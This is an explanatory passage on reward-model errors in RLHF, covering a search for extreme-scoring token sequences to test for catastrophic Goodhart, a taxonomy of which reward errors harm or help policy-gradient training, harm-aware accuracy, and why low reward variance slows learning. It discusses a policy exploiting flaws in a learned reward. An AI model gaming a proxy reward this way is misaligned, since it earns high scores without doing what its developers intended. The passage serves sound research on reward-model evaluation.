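Sampling reveals little about events rarer than one in 16,000, so the study also searched for token sequences with very high scores. The highest-scoring sequence it found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, and had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the chat model. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 in average reward, while its KL divergence from the chat model would rise by 13 nats.

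This is fairly good evidence that catastrophic Goodhart was not a danger for the larger model. The evidence is about scores rather than errors, but light-tailed scores usually mean light-tailed errors. It does not show that the errors are independent of the true reward, and Kwa and colleagues think they probably are not, so the favourable theorem probably does not apply to these models either.

### Why the size of an error is a poor guide to harm

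Even with good coverage and light tails, two reward models with the same average error can have very different effects on training. Shang and colleagues sort errors by what they do to policy gradient methods:

| Error in the learned reward | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| A bad response scores higher than the best one | Harmful: the policy can learn the bad response |
| A fairly common bad response gets a middling score | Harmful: the policy can get stuck on it |
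| The score is wrong but below the initial average | Usually benign: the response gains no probability |
| The response is very unlikely at the start | Benign for a limited training time |
| A common, mediocre response scores too low | Can be beneficial: the policy avoids getting stuck on it |

The beneficial case arises because policy gradients favour responses that the policy already produces. In the simplest version of their model, the logit of a response (the number that sets its probability) grows at a rate of

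π(y) · (r̂(y) − average reward).

Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 10%, and everything else has a reward of −1. The mediocre response's logit initially grows 89 times as fast as the best one's. The policy soon produces the mediocre response almost every time, and the gradient nearly vanishes, which delays learning the best response. Shang and colleagues prove that this delay can be arbitrarily long if the best response is rare enough at the start. Scoring the mediocre response −1 removes the delay, even though it adds a large error to the reward. If the two responses have similar features, learning one also helps the policy learn the other, and the delay may not occur.

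They saw a related effect with rule-based rewards when they trained a language model to satisfy two constraints at once, such as starting a response with a verb. When one constraint was initially much easier to satisfy, giving half credit for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one. In those cases, rewarding only responses that satisfied both could teach the model both.

Ordinary accuracy counts all wrong rankings equally. Shang and colleagues propose harm-aware accuracy, which doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if the worse response scores below the policy's average, because training is unlikely to reinforce that response. They trained four language models with each of 13 reward models, treating another reward model's scores as the true reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but its rank correlation with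 the gain stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. Giving more weight to likely responses did not consistently help. A developer choosing between reward models would still learn far more by training a policy with each.

Optimisation can also be slow with an accurate reward model. According to Shang and colleagues' summary, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) shows that policy gradients make little progress when a reward model gives a policy's responses nearly equal scores. Suppose one reward model scores three equally likely responses −1, 0 and 1, and another scores them −0.01, 0 and 0.01. Both rank every pair correctly, but the initial gradient is 100 times smaller with the second model.

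Multiplying the second model's scores by 100 would solve that problem. Rescaling would not help a reward model that separates good benchmark answers from terrible ones but barely distinguishes between the answers a particular policy writes. Even with high benchmark accuracy, that model could train this policy slowly, while a policy whose answers varied more in quality might learn quickly from the same scores.
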